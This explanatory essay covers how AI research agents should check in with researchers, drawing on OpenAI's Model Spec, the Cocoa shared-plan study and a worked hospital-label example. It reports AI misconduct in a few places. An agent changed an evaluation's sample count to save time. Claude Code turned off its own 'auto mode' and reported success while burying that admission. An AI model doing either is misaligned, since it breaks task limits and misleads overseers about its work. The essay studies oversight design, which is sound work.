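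The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives fairly specific guidance on when the model should check with the user, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model should check when it sees a new opportunity the user might want, or when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. It can point out consequences they have overlooked. But OpenAI tells it not to treat its prediction of what they will eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made".

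In the hospital case, the assistant should therefore propose the study of the labels before starting it, even if it is almost certain the researcher will agree. Under Horvitz's calculation, it could have started without asking once it was confident enough.

For smaller choices, OpenAI says in an earlier post about the Model Spec that it expects agents to fill in unstated details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The assistant could choose a statistical test, but it should take more care before overwriting the hospital's label file or emailing the staff. This still leaves choices that look like details but turn out to matter, such as the number of samples in an evaluation, which one of Zimmer's agents changed to save time.

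A user can also switch off some of these protections. OpenAI (2025) set out a hierarchy of rules in the previous version, and it remains essentially unchanged. Nobody can override a "root" rule from within a conversation, but users can explicitly override a "user" rule. Mowshowitz reports with regret that OpenAI has moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, though this may make little practical difference.

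Under the new version, models should also say when they disagree with a decision and support human attempts to correct them. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should warn people that they are making a mistake and then let them make it.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. In the hospital case, the two approaches would probably lead to the same behaviour. An assistant following OpenAI's rules should check with the researcher because it has found an opportunity they might want, and an assistant with the character of a good colleague would presumably mention the labels too. The approaches might differ more if the researcher had asked for no interruptions before Friday and the label problem was about to spoil an experiment on Thursday. Specific rules make an assistant easier to predict,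 but good judgement may work better in situations the rules don't cover.

Publishing a norm doesn't guarantee that models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave, using the developers' own models as judges. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. Those models are now old, but a researcher still has reason to want controls that don't depend on the assistant's good behaviour.

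### A plan that both sides can edit

One such control is a shared plan. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, describe a document editor in which a researcher and an agent write and carry out a plan together:

1. The researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it.
2. The researcher picks one, edits the steps and assigns each to the agent or to themselves.
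3. The agent works through its steps, either one at a time or continuously, and pauses when it reaches a step that belongs to the researcher.
4. The researcher can correct the result of any step, for instance by removing an irrelevant paper, and run the later steps again with the correction.

In the hospital case, the agent might list published reasons why such models fail at new hospitals, and the researcher might decide which ones could apply here. The agent couldn't move past that step until the researcher had finished it. If the agent had missed a step about labels, the researcher could add it.

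Before building Cocoa, Feng and colleagues interviewed nine doctoral students and looked at their project notes. All of them wanted AI to help with the literature, but they preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said that tinkering with papers produced ideas, so automating it might remove something as useful as the result. Another wanted inspiration from AI but didn't want it to make the final decisions, mainly because they worried about losing a sense of ownership.

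Sixteen researchers then worked on unfinished tasks from their own projects in 90-minute sessions, each doing one task with Cocoa and another with an ordinary chat window beside the document. Both used the same agent, built on GPT-4o, with the same tools for searching papers. The researchers found the agent easier to steer in Cocoa, and Cocoa was no harder to use. Seven researchers also used Cocoa in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly between themselves and the agent.

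This is some of the most direct evidence that a design can make an agent easier to redirect. But the comparison was small, everyone in it worked in or near computer science, and the ratings reflect how steerable the agent felt to them. The chat version also had no editable plan. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that also testing a version where users approved a plan beforehand would have helped show which part of the design caused the difference.

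If the researcher changes a step so much that the rest of the plan no longer fits, Cocoa removes the later steps and writes new ones. This is convenient, but it gives some control back to the agent. Suppose the researcher replaces "compare sequencing machines" with "compare labelling procedures", and the next step was to ask a doctor about unusual patients. Cocoa might delete the step involving the doctor even though the researcher still wanted it. Showing the old and new plans side by side would make the deletion easier to notice.

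Feng and colleagues also cite evidence that involving people improves the work itself. Schmidgall and colleagues found that a system designed to automate whole research projects produced significantly better results when people took part at each stage. A study by He and colleagues found that involving users while an agent carried out a plan could improve the agent's performance considerably, but demanded a lot of mental effort from the users.

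### How often to stop

An agent that works for days can't consult the researcher about everything, because each stop takes effort. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* proposes a research programme on how people can guide such agents. It calls for infrastructure that keeps an accurate record of the work, interfaces that people can understand and act on, and concepts and techniques that help researchers reason about the agents' work and guide it. It separates projects with a known destination from those that have only a direction. In the second kind, the researcher needs to know which paths the agent explored, which it abandoned, and which it never tried and why, even when the result is good.

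The author gives an example of how easily people miss this. Claude Code was looking for a way to subvert its own "auto mode", a setting the author was studying, and reported success. The author asked it to refine the attack and only became suspicious a few turns later. The agent had simply turned auto mode off, and had said so somewhere in a mass of text.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research* suggests comparing guidance given where the work branches, at regular intervals, or continuously. It has no results yet, but simple arithmetic shows the trade-off. Suppose an agent runs 40 experiments, and the result of one, equally likely to be any of the 40, would make the researcher change direction.

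| When the agent stops | Stops in 40 experiments | Average number of experiments run after the surprise, before the next stop |
|---|---|---|
| After every experiment | 40 | 0 |
| After every 5 | 8 | 2 |
| After every 10 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Only at the end | 1 | 19.5 |

Suppose the agent stops after every ten experiments and also whenever it notices something surprising. If it notices 80 percent of important surprises, the average number of wasted experiments falls from 4.5 to 0.9, with at most one extra stop, assuming no false alarms. Relying only on the agent's alarms would be risky, since the models in Cui's tests were often poor at recognising false results. The regular stops give the researcher a chance to find what the agent missed.

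A commenter on the proposal warns against treating every departure from the plan as a fault. Major changes in science often begin as a series of anomalies, so a system that only suppresses deviations could filter out the most important observations. At each stop, the researcher therefore needs to check both whether the agent has gone wrong and whether it has found something worth following.

Another commenter objects that researchers won't need special tools to guide agents if the agents develop good taste and report faithfully. The author concedes that the case for these tools is weaker for an agent as capable and well aligned as a person, but doubts that we could currently tell when an agent had become one.

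### Working rules

The evidence so far supports some habits better than others. In this table, "tested" means someone measured the habit's effect, "argued for" means researchers or developers recommend it without such a test, and "plausible" means it follows from other findings.

| Rule for the assistant | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the researcher's ideas before suggesting any | Tested, but not in research | People who thought first felt more ownership of what they wrote |
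| Offer a few distinct directions | Partly tested | Options helped simulated users with vague goals, and ten researchers couldn't finish reading a long set of suggestions |
| Give the case against each direction | Plausible | It makes the directions easier to compare |
| Say what it left out and why | Argued for | Ai2 proposes checks for omitted evidence |
| Propose a pivot without starting it | Argued for | OpenAI's norms; Du and Chung tested a pivot rule only in combination with another mechanism |
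| Act freely only on cheap, reversible steps | Argued for | Horvitz's principles and OpenAI's norms |
| Stop at agreed points for a decision | Partly tested | Cocoa and the experiments that Feng and colleagues cite |

An assistant should keep its case against each direction short and specific, such as "This needs records we may not be able to get," so that the researcher has something to check. When Balani and Panda told their model to be brutal, it explained away real effects, so an assistant that attacks every idea could talk a researcher out of a good one.

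The order of the options may also matter. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* describes its author's habit of accepting one of the next steps an agent listed instead of typing a different one. It suggests moving the "Do something different" box from the bottom of the list to the top. This would take little effort to try, though nobody has reported testing it.

The assistant's list of what it left out can include only directions it considered. The list would show that the assistant had dropped the labels because they seemed unrelated, but not that it had never thought of them. The list could still help people outside the project. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and recommends keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices.

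"Reversible" needs a stricter meaning in research than in ordinary computing. Suppose the assistant tries five cut-off dates for excluding the hospital's early samples and shows the researcher how the model scores with each. It can delete the files afterwards, but the researcher can no longer choose a date without knowing which one gives the best score. Permission to take small steps should therefore cover what the assistant may look at as well as what it may change. It should also set an overall limit, because fifty small steps can together change the direction of the project.

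### The labels, with someone to ask and without

In the hospital case, suppose the assistant is halfway through comparing the sequencing machines when it finds the change in labelling. It writes: "This hospital changed how it labels responders halfway through the collection period. 180 of its 400 samples are labelled the old way. I haven't checked any other hospital. What do you make of it?" The researcher replies that this could explain the poor scores and asks what the options are.

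The assistant offers two options. It could score the model separately on early and late samples, which would take an afternoon, but a difference might have another cause because the hospital also replaced a sequencing machine that year. Or the team could study whether the labels mean the same thing at every hospital. This is a new question that would take about three weeks to study, and the study might fail if the other hospitals kept no record of their procedures. The assistant says it dropped a third idea, reassessing each patient's response from scans, because the dataset contains no scans. It recommends studying all the hospitals, since the model's good scores elsewhere depend on those labels, and says it hasn't started either option.

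"Neither for now," the researcher answers. "I promised the hospital the machine comparison by Friday, so finish that first." The assistant warns that mixing early and late samples could distort the comparison. It asks to mark each sample as early or late so the team can separate them afterwards, and the researcher agrees. The assistant finishes the comparison, mentions the change in labelling in its report, and records that the researcher postponed the other two directions and why. It doesn't bring them up again before Friday unless it learns something new, for example that a second hospital also changed its procedure.

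The researcher knew about the promise to the hospital, which wasn't in any file the assistant had read. They may still be making a mistake, but the early and late marks make it easier to change course next week.

If the researcher were a first-year doctoral student, the assistant might wait longer before offering directions. It could show the student the two labelling procedures and suggest working out how each would classify the same patient. A student who discovers that some patients count as responders under only one procedure may learn to check labels in future projects. But Kumar and colleagues found that practising with hints could leave people worse at solving puzzles alone, so the student should sometimes examine a dataset without any help. If the student rejected the study because they thought labels couldn't affect a model's score, the assistant should explain the error before accepting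 the decision, but it would have nothing to correct if they rejected it because their supervisor needed the machine comparison.

An expert with five minutes between meetings needs a much shorter message. The assistant could skip the opening question and write that the labels changed halfway through, that it recommends a three-week study of all the hospitals, that the main risk is missing records, and that it will continue with the machines until it hears back. The expert can reply with one word or ask for the other option. If they don't reply, the assistant should keep to the approved work, because silence may only mean they haven't read the message.

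The assistant has nobody to ask during an overnight run, so the researcher has to make some decisions before leaving. Suppose they allow the assistant one hour for anything unexpected in the data. When it finds the change at nine in the evening, it can count the early labels and mark the samples, then return to the machines. It shouldn't begin the larger study, even if it could do much of the computing by morning. Its morning report should open with the labels and the decision it needs from the researcher, then give the night's results.

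An assistant running analyses overnight might discover something that makes the remaining runs pointless, such as errors in the records of which machine processed each sample. The assistant should then stop, which could leave most of the night's computing time unused. To avoid this, the researcher can approve a fallback before going home, such as comparing tissue preparation if the machine comparison is no longer possible.
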